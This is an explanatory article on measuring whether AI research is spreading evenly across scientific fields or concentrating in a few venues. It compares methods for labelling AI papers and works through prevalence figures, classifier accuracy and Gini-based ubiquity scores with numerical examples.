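# Measuring whether AI research is spreading across scientific fields or growing as a bubble

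## What diffusion and a bubble mean for a body of research

Bibliometrics is the study of research through its publication records, which show how many papers appear, in which journals, on which subjects, and which earlier papers they cite. These records show that papers involving artificial intelligence (AI) have increased steeply since about 2015 in almost every discipline, from engineering to the humanities. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, cites Stanford University's AI Index, which lists about 80,000 AI-related publications in the natural sciences in 2025, over a quarter more than in 2024.

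A rise like that may mean that researchers throughout a discipline are taking up AI, much as they once took up computers. Or a few journals, topics or research groups may be producing most of the new papers while everyone else carries on as before. People call this second kind of growth a "bubble", but they also use the word for a prediction that interest in AI will suddenly fall away. A count of papers alone can't distinguish these possibilities.

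### One growth curve, two histories

Suppose a field has ten journals, and each journal publishes 100 papers a year, two of them on AI. The field then publishes 1,000 papers a year, 20 of them on AI. Some years later it publishes 1,200 papers a year, 200 of them on AI. The number of AI papers has grown tenfold, and their prevalence, meaning their share of the field's papers in a given year, has risen from 2% to 16.7%.

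Suppose first that all ten journals shared equally in the growth of AI papers. Each now prints 120 papers, 20 of them on AI. Suppose instead that a new AI journal prints 170 papers, all on AI, while the ten old journals together went from 20 AI papers to 30. Each old journal then prints 103 papers, three of them on AI.

| | Earlier year | Later year, growth in all journals | Later year, growth in one new journal |
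|---|---|---|---|
| Papers in the field | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| AI papers in the field | 20 | 200 | 200 |
| Prevalence in the field | 2% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| AI papers in the ten old journals | 20 | 200 | 30 |
| AI share of the old journals' papers | 2% | 16.7% | 2.9% |

Graphs of AI papers per year and of prevalence look the same for both histories. The old journals would differ, because AI papers would make up one in six of their papers under the shared growth and about one in 34 in the other history.

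*Oil & Water?* (Duede, Dolan and colleagues, May 2024) studied this problem using some 77 million papers from 20 fields. It counted a paper as AI-engaged if its abstract contained at least one term from a list of AI vocabulary. The test is deliberately loose, so a paper that trains a neural network and a philosopher's critique of neural networks both pass. AI adoption, the use of AI as a method in the study itself, is narrower, and a word list cannot identify it.

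They argued that engagement can grow without becoming more ubiquitous. They defined ubiquity as engagement that is widespread within and across subfields, rather than limited to a small proportion of a field's scientists or groups. In their example, which resembles the new-journal history above, new venues (journals and conferences) appear within a field and publish most of its new AI work. They called this "bubble-like" because the field's total would rise through activity in the new venues, without broad change in the rest of the field. To check for this pattern, they computed a ubiquity score from how unequally a field's AI papers are distributed among its venues.

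Duede and colleagues use venues as stand-ins for subdisciplines, since a journal usually serves a community with its own questions, methods and standards of evidence. That is reasonable, but it can mislead in both directions. The 170 papers in the new journal might come from 170 laboratories that used to publish all over the field and moved because the new editors knew how to review AI work. AI would then have reached a good share of the field's researchers, even though their papers appeared in one journal. Conversely, one very productive group could place an AI paper in every journal and make a narrow fashion look widespread. Diffusion in the full sense is growth spread widely across a field's venues, topics and research groups, while concentrated growth comes mostly from a few of them. A field can pass the test on venues but fail it on topics or groups.

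### Concentration now and collapse later

The other sense of "bubble" comes from financial markets, where a price climbs far above an asset's worth and then crashes. *Limited diffusion of scientific knowledge forecasts collapse* (Kang, Danziger and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to biomedicine, with attention, measured in citations, in place of price. A collapse is an abrupt and lasting drop in attention to an area that had drawn more of it than expected, as happened with research on regrowing heart muscle from stem cells.

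Anyone with the publication records can check how concentrated papers are this year, but nobody can date a collapse until it has happened. So a critic who shows that 170 of a field's 200 AI papers appeared in one journal has established concentrated growth but not whether anyone will be reading that journal in ten years.

Limited diffusion and later collapse do tend to go together. Kang and colleagues followed 28,504 biomedical subfields and measured how far each one's influence spread, using the average distance between its papers and the papers that cited them. One version measured distance through networks of collaborating scientists, so a subfield scored low when its citations came mainly from people close to its own authors. By a subfield age of 20 years, 22.5% of the lowest-scoring tenth had collapsed, about two and a half times the 9.1% in the highest-scoring tenth, though most subfields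 in both groups survived.

Both exceptions could easily arise. A specialty may be compact because its problem is narrow; Kang and colleagues remark that a breast cancer therapy is no worse for being irrelevant to heart disease. And an idea that has spread through a whole discipline can lose its following everywhere at once if something better replaces it. The measures also differ, since Kang and colleagues looked at who cites an area, whereas the new-journal example concerns where an area publishes. A field's only AI journal could still be read and cited across science.

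A collapse of AI research as a whole has been predicted but not observed. Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, tracked the use of AI methods in 46 fields up to 2024 and found no evident stagnation in any of them. This is only weak evidence against a future collapse, because the biomedical subfields that collapsed had looked unusually popular beforehand.

### Across fields and within them

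"Spread" is also ambiguous. AI may spread across fields, so that cardiology, economics and history all have some of it, or within a field, so that most parts of cardiology have some of it. A survey that recorded one prevalence figure per field would list the invented field at 16.7% and count AI as having spread throughout it, with or without the new journal. If twenty fields each had a journal like that, AI would have reached all twenty but only a small part of each.

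Castro-Torres and colleagues found a roughly similar pattern, though they measured adoption, whereas Duede and colleagues measured engagement. Between 2005 and 2024 the share of papers using AI methods at least quadrupled in every field except control and systems engineering, where it started high and still almost tripled. In 2024 AI methods appeared in 10.7% of the physical science and engineering papers that reported any method, but in only 2.8% of those in the social sciences and humanities. Within most fields, however, AI papers are more concentrated by topic than other papers are. The top five topics among AI papers typically account for a share of those papers about 20 percentage points larger than the share of other papers in their own top five topics.

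Duede and colleagues found AI-engaged papers spreading across more of the venues in every field they studied. The two findings are compatible even if we set aside the difference between engagement and adoption, because papers can spread widely across venues while concentrating heavily on one topic. For example, dozens of medical journals can each publish papers on reading scans with neural networks.

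### The databases and their labels

Studies on this scale depend on bibliographic databases, which catalogue papers and the links between them. Duede and colleagues used Semantic Scholar, described in *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (Kinney, Anastasiades and colleagues, 2023). The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle builds it from publishers' feeds, preprint servers and its own web crawler. In January 2023 it held 205 million papers, 550,000 venues and 2.4 billion citation links. Castro-Torres and colleagues used OpenAlex, a free catalogue that a nonprofit launched in 2022 after Microsoft closed its own academic index. Borrego and Urbano (2025), in *OpenAlex*, found that it held 271.3 million works in November 2025.

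Both catalogues have large gaps. Borrego and Urbano found that 40% of OpenAlex's records had no abstract and 64% showed no references. Semantic Scholar had 205 million papers but only 40 million links from papers to venues. Shares and trends would still be fairly reliable if the gaps were random, but they are not. Borrego and Urbano relay a finding by van Eck and Waltman that Elsevier, Taylor & Francis, the engineering publisher IEEE and the American Chemical Society deposited no abstracts in 2023 and 2024 with Crossref, a registry that supplies much of OpenAlex's data. A search of abstracts for AI terms can therefore miss AI papers from some publishers far more often than from others, which can distort measures of how evenly AI papers are distributed across journals.

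Algorithms also assign papers to fields. Semantic Scholar's staff labelled some venues by hand, gave each venue's label to all its papers, and trained a classifier on the result. A paper can receive several fields, and 60 million papers had none. OpenAlex gives each classified work one primary topic from a list of about 4,500, and each topic belongs to one of 252 subfields and one of 26 fields. A paper that trains a neural network to find tumours can therefore appear under both medicine and computer science in Semantic Scholar, while OpenAlex has to choose one as primary.

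How papers are assigned to fields affects the measured prevalence of AI. If a classifier assigned 60 of the invented field's 200 AI papers to computer science, the field would be left with 1,140 papers, 140 of them on AI. Its AI prevalence would drop from 16.7% to 12.3% without any change in what its researchers did. *When AI Classifies* (2026) raises this concern about public administration, where OpenAlex's labels may miss work that spans disciplines, especially AI research.

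In October 2026 OpenAlex replaced its classifier. Its documentation, *Topics*, reports that the new field labels agree with those of two AI judges 89.6% of the time, while the old ones agreed 44.0% of the time. It notes that this comparison favours the new system because the judges, like the new classifier, worked from the title and abstract. On preprints whose authors had chosen a category, the gap was much smaller, with 83% agreement for the new labels and 75% for the old. The old labels were probably more accurate than the 44% suggests, but Castro-Torres and colleagues had to rely on them because they downloaded their data in February 2025.

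Even raw totals depend on the date of the download. Casey M (2026), in *17 million duplicate works merged*, reports that OpenAlex removed that many duplicates at the start of November 2026. A paper often enters the catalogue several times, as a preprint, a journal article and a repository copy. Twelve days later the number of citations rose by 15%, from 3.04 to 3.48 billion. Meyer (2026), in *444 million new citations*, attributes the rise to new software that had begun to recognise references without a digital identifier. A trend drawn from two versions of the database would mix changes in research with changes in record-keeping.

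### Citations and distances between papers

A citation is an entry in a paper's reference list, and it roughly shows which earlier work the authors drew on. With enough citations, an analyst can examine whether other researchers in a field cite its AI papers or whether those papers mostly cite one another.

Another way to compare papers is by subject. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a paper's text, so that papers on similar subjects end up close together. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, none of which has a plain meaning. Suppose instead that an embedding had only two numbers, the first for how much a paper is about computing and the second for how much it is about medicine. A report of a heart drug trial might be at (0, 2), a paper on reading heart scans with a neural network at (3, 4), and a paper on a new training algorithm at (5, 0).

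Cosine similarity compares the directions in which two such points lie, as seen from the origin. For papers A and B the recipe is to multiply their first numbers together, multiply their second numbers together, add the results, and divide by the product of the two lengths:

cos(A, B) = (A₁B₁ + A₂B₂) / (|A| × |B|)

The length |A| is the point's distance from the origin, √(A₁² + A₂²). The drug trial has length 2 and the scan paper has length 5, so their similarity is (0×3 + 2×4) / (2×5) = 0.8. For the scan paper and the algorithm paper, the similarity is (3×5 + 4×0) / (5×5) = 0.6. The drug trial and the algorithm paper have nothing in common, so their similarity is 0. Moving the scan paper to (6, 8) would not change these similarities, because they depend only on direction. The same calculation works for embeddings with hundreds of numbers. To compare whole groups, analysts average the embeddings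 in each group and take the cosine between these averages, called centroids.

Duede and colleagues used embeddings from SPECTER2, a model that reads titles and abstracts. Its developers trained it to place papers that cite each other closer together than papers that don't, so similarity between embeddings partly reflects citation habits. If an embedding study and a citation study both find that AI papers are separate from the rest of a field, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measures would be.

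Distance in such a space also does not show whether AI work and other work fit together in practice. Duede and colleagues compared the two to oil and water because AI papers were spreading across venues without mixing well in subject matter. Richardson (2026), in *AI and science are colliding. How will they fuse?*, objects, citing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Researchers who built on it were more likely than others to publish new protein structures and confirm them by experiment, which looks like mixing. AlphaFold 2 is a single tool, free and unusually accurate, so it cannot overturn an average over 20 fields. But a laboratory can put a prediction and an experiment into the same paper, and the abstract may still be some distance from the centre of its field.

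## Counting AI papers in each field

Measuring how much of a field's research involves AI requires deciding which papers count as AI papers. In a pilot test by Castro-Torres and colleagues, experienced researchers needed about half a minute per abstract. At that pace, one person would need roughly a thousand years of full-time work to classify the 228 million works in their study. Large studies therefore use software to identify AI papers, but their results differ widely. AI papers make up nearly 9% of the total in one study and 0.75% in another.

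Three invented medical papers help show why. A cardiologist's abstract describes a neural network that reads heart scans. An ethicist's essay asks whether hospitals should trust neural networks. A hospital statistician uses machine learning to fill gaps in patient records but mentions this only in the paper's methods section.

### Searching abstracts for AI terms

Duede and colleagues built a list of AI terms, starting with a few obvious "seed" terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". To find more, they downloaded the papers in four AI-heavy sections of the preprint repository arXiv and ran word2vec on the text. This program gives each word an embedding based on the words that tend to appear around it. For each seed term, the team added the ten terms with the highest cosine similarity to it. AI experts at the University of Chicago, Harvard and Argonne National Laboratory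 then removed terms likely to catch unrelated papers and added others. The team did this expansion and review three times.

Removing ambiguous terms matters because ten seed terms can add up to a hundred new ones in a single round. "Convolutional" has mathematical uses unrelated to AI, and "ML" can mean millilitre as well as machine learning, so neither belongs on the list. A paper counts as AI if its abstract contains at least one listed term, so the cardiologist's and the ethicist's papers count, but the statistician's does not.

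Earlier studies have also used word searches. In 2021, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos mapped the rise of deep learning, and Hajkowicz and colleagues searched for AI terms in publications from 1960 to 2021, in fields from physics to the arts. Gao and Wang's *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research* (2023), which appeared in a journal in 2024 under a slightly different title, took its phrases from papers that Microsoft's academic index had filed under five AI fields, and counted any paper that mentioned at least one of them as "AI-using". That label would include papers that discuss AI without using it, such as the ethicist's essay.

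A few phrases can dominate a keyword count of AI papers. In *Drivers and Barriers of AI Adoption and Use in Scientific Research* (2023), "neural network" alone matched 45% of the AI papers. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) used 203 keywords, narrowed from 364 candidates, and found 5.19 million AI papers since 2000 in Scopus, a commercial database. The keyword "image processing" matched 579,306 papers. Plenty of image processing involves no AI in the modern sense, so including or excluding that one phrase can change the total by hundreds of thousands of papers.

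At the other extreme, the OECD's AI observatory counts a paper only if OpenAlex has tagged it with "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" as a subject. A paper on speech recognition with neither tag is left out. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) follows the same rule. The rule probably lets in few papers that aren't about AI but misses much applied work.

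AI vocabulary also changes over time. Duede and colleagues chose their list of terms to capture AI as researchers now conceive it. AI research up to the 1980s relied on hand-written rules and logic and used different terms. A 1985 paper on a rule-based program for medical diagnosis might contain none of the terms on the list. If the list misses such papers, it undercounts early AI research and makes later growth look steeper than it was.

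### Training a classifier on AI journals

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model instead of a word list to identify AI papers. They fine-tuned BERT, an established model, by training it further on example papers, which they labelled by place of publication rather than by hand.

In the first stage, the team used 26,165 papers from eight well-known AI journals and conferences as positive examples. OpenAlex had also assigned each of these papers to one of six natural sciences. The negative examples were a random 1% of the other papers in those sciences, 291,035 in all. The team trained one model on titles and another on abstracts, then averaged the two models' estimates of the probability that a paper involves AI.

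In the second stage, Hao and colleagues ran this rough classifier over all of OpenAlex and averaged the probabilities for each venue. They now counted a venue as an AI venue if it had more than 100 papers and an average above 80%, or if its name included "machine learning" or "artificial intelligence". This gave them 31,311 positive examples from a broader set of venues, which they used to train the classifier further. The finished classifier labelled 310,957 of 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology as AI papers. The team left out computer science and mathematics because it wanted to study scientists who apply AI methods, and researchers in those two fields mostly develop them.

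Labeling papers by venue is easy but imprecise. The classifier was trained to recognize papers like those in AI venues, and a clinical paper that mentions a machine-learning model in half a sentence does not look much like them. The random negatives must also have included some papers that did use AI but were labeled non-AI. Both problems probably make the classifier too strict. It should easily count the cardiologist's paper as AI and reject the statistician's. It could accept or reject the ethicist's essay, which shares vocabulary with papers in AI venues but reports no model of its own.

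### Extracting the methods first

Castro-Torres and colleagues wanted to count papers that used AI, not those that only discussed it, so they looked for the methods used in each paper. They used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small language model that they could run on their own supercomputer, and prompted it twice per paper. In the first prompt, they gave it the abstract and asked it to copy the sentences about methods word for word. In the second, they gave it only those sentences and asked it to indicate whether any AI-related method was mentioned and to list all the methods used.

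The two-prompt split is meant to exclude papers like the ethicist's. Remarks on whether hospitals should trust neural networks do not describe a method, so the first prompt should filter them out. The procedure still sometimes counted reviews of AI research as AI research, and it made errors with terms such as "autoinducer", a signalling molecule in bacteria, and "artificial limb".

Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) sorted AI papers into four modes in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* "Tool" papers apply an existing AI model, "adaptation" papers modify one for a problem in their field, and "foundational" papers develop new AI methods. "Discussion" papers refer to AI without using it, and Ding and colleagues dropped them from the analysis. Of the remaining 697,551 papers, about 50% were tool papers, 41% adaptation papers and 9% foundational papers. AI papers made up 61.9% of the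 full sample, but that share doesn't measure how common AI papers are, because the sample included only 2% of the non-AI papers for comparison.

Reference lists can also be used to identify AI papers. *Translating AI into scientific impact* (2026) covers 12.8 million papers outside computer science from 360 institutions and measures their use of AI knowledge by whether they cite AI research. This approach could count the statistician's paper, whose abstract doesn't mention AI, if it cites the source of its method. It could also count the ethicist's paper. But it would miss many papers that use AI, since Castro-Torres and colleagues found that about a quarter of the papers that used AI methods cited no computer science.

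### How accurate the labels are

Two percentages describe the errors of a classifier. Precision is the share of the papers it labels as AI that really are AI papers. Recall is the share of the real AI papers that it finds. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A classifier scores 1 if it makes no mistakes, and a low value on either measure pulls the score down.

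Duede and colleagues report neither precision nor recall for their word list. Hao and colleagues asked twelve people with AI research experience to label 1,320 papers, with three people labeling each paper, and treated the majority label as correct. The labelers hardly ever disagreed. Their Fleiss's kappa was 0.964, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Against these labels, Hao and colleagues' classifier had an average F1 score of 0.875.

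Castro-Torres and colleagues had five people code 911 abstracts, again with three coders for each abstract. The coders gave the same answer on AI methods in only 75.4% of cases. Their task was harder because the abstracts came from every domain, including the humanities, and they had to judge what the researchers had done as well as what the paper was about. After settling disagreements among themselves, the coders compared their answers with the model's and settled those differences too. Against the final labels, the model had a precision of 85.8%, a recall of 97.9% and an F1 score of 0.914. Against the labels from before the comparison, the figures were 83.0%, 96.2% and 0.891. These earlier labels are the fairer test because the coders had not yet seen the model's answers.

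Castro-Torres and colleagues report 6.7% false negatives and 0.88% false positives, and conclude that they are unlikely to have overestimated AI adoption. These two percentages appear to be swapped, because the model's precision of 85.8% means that about one in seven of the papers it labelled as AI was not an AI paper, while its recall of 97.9% means that it missed about one real AI paper in 48.

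The recall figure would also be lower outside the test. The model had labelled about a third of the 911 abstracts as AI, a far larger share than in the whole database. If the share was exactly a third, the test contained 304 abstracts labelled as AI, 261 of them correctly, and about six AI papers that the model had missed among the other 607. If the model labelled 400 of 10,000 papers as AI at the same error rates, 343 of those labels would be correct, but it would also miss nearly 90 AI papers among the remaining 9,600. It would therefore find only 80% of the roughly 430 real AI papers.

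The errors almost cancel in this example, so they hardly affect the estimate of prevalence (4% instead of 4.3%). They matter more in studies that compare AI papers with other papers, because they put some papers in the wrong group. These figures rest on only six missed papers, so the real recall could be well above or below 80%. The same caution applies to Hao and colleagues. At the rate they found, a random sample of 1,320 papers would have contained about ten AI papers, too few for a stable score, so their sample probably had a higher share of AI papers than the literature does.

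### The results side by side

The newest counts come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by the university's institute for human-centred AI. It reports 80,150 natural science papers for 2025, up from 63,547 in 2024, using data from the commercial database Web of Science. The Index describes these as papers that mention AI, so the count is closer to a measure of engagement with AI than of adoption.

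| | What makes a paper an AI paper | Papers in the comparison | Years | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duede and colleagues | An AI term in the abstract | Papers with English abstracts in 20 fields | 2022 | Nearly 9% |
| Hao and colleagues | Title and abstract resemble those in AI venues | English papers in six natural sciences | 1980–2025, pooled | 0.75% |
| Castro-Torres and colleagues | An AI method in the abstract | Works that report any method: physical sciences and engineering | 2024 | 10.7% |
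| | | Life sciences | 2024 | 4.4% |
| | | Health sciences | 2024 | 3.8% |
| | | Social sciences and humanities | 2024 | 2.8% |
| Stanford HAI | A mention of AI | Natural science papers in Web of Science | 2025 | 6.8% |

The 0.75% figure from Hao and colleagues is low largely because it is an average over 45 years, during most of which hardly anyone in these sciences used AI. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, of which two involve AI in each of the first 40 years and 50 in each of the last five. AI papers then make up 0.73% of the field's total over the 45 years, but 5% of its papers from the last five. Hao and colleagues also leave out computer science, which lowers their figure further.

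The denominators also differ. Castro-Torres and colleagues divide by the number of works that report a method, because a purely theoretical essay could hardly have adopted AI as a method. About half of all works reported one in 2024, so their shares would be roughly half as large if measured against all works, or about 5% in the physical sciences and engineering and between 1% and 2% in the social sciences and humanities. The gap between their shares and those of Duede and colleagues is therefore wider than it looks in the table.

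Most of the remaining difference comes from differing definitions. To measure this, Castro-Torres and colleagues also searched their abstracts for 60 AI terms, as a proxy for engagement with AI. In the physical and social sciences, engagement stayed above adoption throughout. The researchers suggest that the extra papers in engineering and computing develop AI methods without applying them to a research question, while those in the social sciences discuss AI. Engagement and adoption stayed close until 2002 in the life sciences and until 2014 in medicine. Part of the gap may still come from the word list, which includes, for example, "fine tuning", a term physicists use for a puzzle about the constants of nature.

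The studies also use different definitions of AI. Hao and colleagues list principal component analysis, a statistical technique that long predates computers, among the AI methods that scientists adopt most, while Castro-Torres and colleagues list it as ordinary statistics.

These choices can greatly change the estimated share of AI papers in computer science. Stanford HAI used a classifier that matches titles and abstracts to a catalogue of 15,000 computing topics, and counted about 258,000 AI publications in computer science in 2024, or 40.9% of the field's output in OpenAlex. Castro-Torres and colleagues used the same database and year, and found AI methods in 23.5% of the computer science works that reported a method. If about half of the field's works reported a method, those using AI made up around 12% of its output, less than a third of Stanford HAI's share.

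Duede and colleagues report that AI engagement grew by 1,293%, or nearly fourteenfold, between 1985 and 2022. Castro-Torres and colleagues interpret this as growth in the number of AI papers, but the accompanying graphs show AI papers as a share of all papers. If the figure refers to the share, AI-engaged papers made up about 0.65% of all papers in 1985. If the number of AI papers grew by 1,293% instead, their share grew much less, because the total number of papers also rose.

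Hao and colleagues found that the AI share of papers rose about elevenfold in geology and 52-fold in biology between 1980 and 2025. According to the supplement to their earlier preprint, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, growth at first continued at its previous rate and then sped up across disciplines. A delay would be expected, since research and peer review take time.

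### What abstracts leave out

The word list, the BERT classifier and the two-prompt procedure use only titles and abstracts, so they miss papers that use AI but don't mention it there. To check how many, Castro-Torres and colleagues examined 347,522 articles from 2003 to 2024 in *PLOS ONE*, a large journal that publishes in all the sciences and makes its full text freely available. They located each article's methods section and ran it through the same kind of prompt as the abstracts. They identified 7,202 articles (2.1%) as using AI methods based on their abstracts, and 26,390 (7.6%) based on their methods sections.

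| Domain | AI share from abstracts | AI share from full text | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences and engineering | 5.0% | 17.0% | 3.4 |
| Social sciences and humanities | 2.4% | 11.2% | 4.7 |
| Life sciences | 1.6% | 7.1% | 4.4 |
| Health sciences | 1.5% | 4.5% | 3.0 |

Multiplying the 2024 shares by these ratios would be a mistake. *PLOS ONE* favours empirical and quantitative work, and Castro-Torres and colleagues doubt that AI adoption in general is as high as the journal's full texts suggest. They also did not check the full-text labels against human judgement. Methods sections are long and name many programs and techniques, so a language model has more chances to detect AI use by mistake. Still, false positives could explain an undercount of this size only if there were a great many of them.

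Searching only abstracts misses a larger share of AI papers in the social sciences than in the physical sciences, which exaggerates the gap between them. AI appears about twice as common in the physical sciences based on abstracts, but one and a half times as common based on full text.

The ratio of the full-text share to the abstract share has also fallen over time, which matters more for studying growth. For articles up to 2019, the AI share was 1.1% by abstract and 5.6% by full text. For 2020 to 2024, it was 4.6% by abstract and 12.4% by full text. The share grew more than fourfold by the first measure and a little over twofold by the second. Both measures rose, and Castro-Torres and colleagues regard the two trends as consistent. But if the full-text figures are roughly right, about half of the fourfold increase came from researchers becoming more willing to mention AI in their abstracts.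 Castro-Torres and colleagues had expected researchers to stop mentioning AI as it became routine, and they attribute the opposite result to more standardised reporting. Fashion may also have contributed, since "machine learning" in an abstract attracts more readers than "regression" does.

### Measuring the spread across fields

Researchers can use the number of AI papers in each field to check whether AI is growing everywhere or mainly in a few fields. One measure is each field's contribution to total growth, the number of AI papers the field added divided by the number all fields added. Another is relative prevalence, the AI share of the field's papers divided by the AI share of papers in all fields together. A value of 1 means that AI is as common in the field as in all fields together.

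The figures from Stanford HAI are enough to work out both. Stanford HAI reports growth of 27% to 28% for the physical and life sciences, so the table uses 27.5% for each.

| | AI papers in 2025 | Growth since 2024 | AI papers added | Contribution to growth | AI share in 2025 | Relative prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences | 33,050 | 27.5% | 7,100 | 41% | 5.84% | 0.86 |
| Life sciences | 28,910 | 27.5% | 6,200 | 36% | 6.48% | 0.95 |
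| Earth science | 20,460 | 23% | 3,800 | 22% | 8.79% | 1.29 |

In Earth science, for example, the relative prevalence is 8.79 / 6.80 = 1.29. The increases across all fields add up to about 17,100 papers, slightly more than the true increase of 16,603, because some papers belong to two fields and are counted twice.

The two measures rank the fields in opposite orders. The physical sciences contributed more to the growth than any other field, although AI is least common there, because they publish more than twice as many papers as Earth science. No field accounts for more than half of the growth and none is far from the average, so at this coarse level AI is spreading fairly evenly across the natural sciences.

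AI use is less even across individual fields than across broad areas of science. In Castro-Torres and colleagues' data for 2024, AI methods appeared in 10% of neuroscience papers that reported a method, 2.3 times the figure for the life sciences as a whole. The share was 5.7% in business and management, twice the average for the social sciences and humanities. Ecology, education, and the arts and humanities were all below 1%. The health sciences varied the least, with nearly every field between 3% and 4% and cardiology highest at 5.4%.

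Growth rates don't show how common AI research is in a field, because an AI share that starts near zero can multiply many times and still be very small. Between 2005 and 2024, the AI share rose 12-fold in the arts and humanities and 23-fold in dentistry. It grew most slowly in control and systems engineering, which still has the second-highest share of all 46 fields, after computer science.

In some fields, the newest growth may come largely from papers that discuss AI rather than use it. An earlier study, *Rise of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Science* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2025), covered generative AI, which produces text and images. According to Jedlička, it found especially strong growth since 2022 in the social sciences, psychology, education and the arts, where researchers now study AI's effects on society. A paper on whether pupils cheat with ChatGPT, for example, does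 not show that education researchers have adopted AI as a method. Jedlička also searched the *Nature* family of journals for "artificial intelligence" and found over 16,000 papers in 2025, more than seventy times as many as in 2015. That count does not separate papers that use AI from papers that discuss it, and it does not adjust for growth in the journals themselves.

### Why a rising share fits both histories

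Suppose that the labels were perfect and every study used the same denominator. The AI share of a field would still be an average over its journals, in which each journal counts in proportion to its size:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ is the AI share of the first journal's papers, w₁ is that journal's share of all the field's papers, and so on for each journal. In the invented field, AI prevalence rose to 16.7% both when the growth was shared and when it came from a new AI journal. With shared growth, each of the ten journals contributes 0.1 × 16.7%, or 1.67 percentage points. With the new AI journal, that journal contributes 14.2 points and the ten old ones together contribute 2.5.

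The AI share rose in all 46 fields, so computer science alone did not produce the growth. But each field's share is an average over journals, topics and groups, so the rise within a field could still come from only a few of them. Dividing science into more fields would leave the same problem within each smaller field. Hao and colleagues found that the AI share grew exponentially, but a cluster of new journals that doubles its output every few years would produce the same curve as a technique that passes from one laboratory to the next.

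Counting researchers as well as papers gives a little more information. Hao and colleagues found that the share of researchers who had adopted AI rose by 135 times in geology and 362 times in physics, far faster than the share of AI papers. A small group of very productive authors is unlikely to have produced that pattern. But everyone on the author list counts as an adopter, even someone who only supplied samples, and thousands of new adopters may all be working on one topic for one group of journals. Distinguishing spread from a bubble requires the separate shares p₁ to pₙ and a measure of their inequality, such as the Gini coefficient.

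## How evenly AI papers are spread across journals and conferences

Duede and colleagues measured how unequally AI papers were distributed among a field's venues, for 20 fields in every year from 1985 to 2022. They used the Gini coefficient, which was devised to measure income inequality but can be applied to any set of amounts that are zero or more. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, for example, applies it to citations, which are more unequally distributed among AI papers than among other papers.

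### The Gini coefficient and the ubiquity score

To compute the coefficient for one field in one year, list its n venues in order, from the lowest AI share to the highest, and call the shares x₁ to xₙ. Then

G = Σ(2i − n − 1)xᵢ / (n Σxᵢ)

where Σ means adding up over all the venues, from i = 1 to i = n. The factor (2i − n − 1) is negative for venues in the lower half of the list and positive for those in the upper half. If all the shares are equal, the negative and positive terms cancel and G is 0. If one venue has all the AI papers, G is (n − 1)/n, which is close to 1 when there are many venues. Duede and colleagues define ubiquity as 1 − G, so that a higher score means a more even spread.

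For five venues with AI shares of 1%, 1%, 2%, 2% and 4%, the factors are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, so the top of the fraction is −4 − 2 + 0 + 4 + 16 = 14. The bottom is 5 × 10 = 50. The Gini coefficient is 14/50 = 0.28 and ubiquity is 0.72.

Vila and Saulo (2025), in *On the bias of the Gini estimator*, equivalently define the Gini coefficient as the expected difference between two amounts drawn at random, divided by twice the mean. If two venues are drawn at random from the five, and the same venue can be drawn twice, their shares differ by 1.12 percentage points on average. The mean share is 2%, so the coefficient is again 1.12/(2 × 2) = 0.28.

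The coefficient depends only on relative differences, so multiplying every share by ten doesn't change it. Shares of 10%, 10%, 20%, 20% and 40% still give 0.28, although the top venue has gained 36 percentage points and the bottom two only nine each. Adding two percentage points to each original share gives 3%, 3%, 4%, 4% and 6%, which halves the coefficient to 0.14. Ubiquity therefore rises when AI's share grows proportionally faster in venues with little AI than in venues with a lot of it.

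If a new journal that publishes only AI papers joins the five venues, the shares become 1%, 1%, 2%, 2%, 4% and 100%, and the coefficient is 504/660 = 0.76. Ubiquity drops from 0.72 to 0.24, although the original five venues haven't changed. This is the pattern that Duede and colleagues wanted to detect. In the invented field of ten journals, ubiquity would stay at 1 if all the journals shared in the growth, but would fall to 0.32 if the growth came from the new AI journal.

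### Ubiquity rose in all 20 fields

Duede and colleagues found that, in every field, ubiquity was higher in 2022 than in 1985 and rose rapidly during the last decade. They concluded that AI is no longer confined to a few specialised areas.

Ubiquity is still low, with a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.09 over all 760 combinations of field and year. That mean corresponds to a Gini coefficient of 0.85. A field would have the same coefficient if 15% of its venues had equal AI shares and the other 85% published no AI papers. The mean covers all 38 years, including the early ones when AI papers were rare, so recent scores are probably higher.

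The rise in ubiquity makes it unlikely that a field's AI papers all appear in venues devoted to AI, which would be the simplest kind of bubble. If they did, the field's ubiquity would equal the fraction of its venues devoted to AI, and reaching 0.15 would require about one venue in seven to publish nothing but AI. That is hard to believe of chemistry or history, so AI papers must have reached many ordinary venues too.

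But ubiquity can rise even when most of the growth comes from one journal. Suppose that at first only one of the five venues publishes AI papers, which make up 4% of its output, so ubiquity is 0.20. Later, the AI shares in the five venues are 1%, 1%, 2%, 2% and 4%, and the new AI journal has opened, so ubiquity is 0.24. If each venue publishes 100 papers a year, the annual number of AI papers has risen from 4 to 110, and 100 of the 106 additional papers (94%) appeared in the new journal.

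New AI journals can raise ubiquity on their own if the field had very little AI to begin with. In a field of 100 equal-sized journals where two have AI shares of 5% and the rest have none, ubiquity is 0.02. If ten new journals open and publish only AI, it rises to 0.09, though the old journals haven't changed. Duede and colleagues expected such growth to lower the score. It does when AI papers are already fairly common across venues, but not necessarily when they are rare.

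### Rare papers look concentrated by chance

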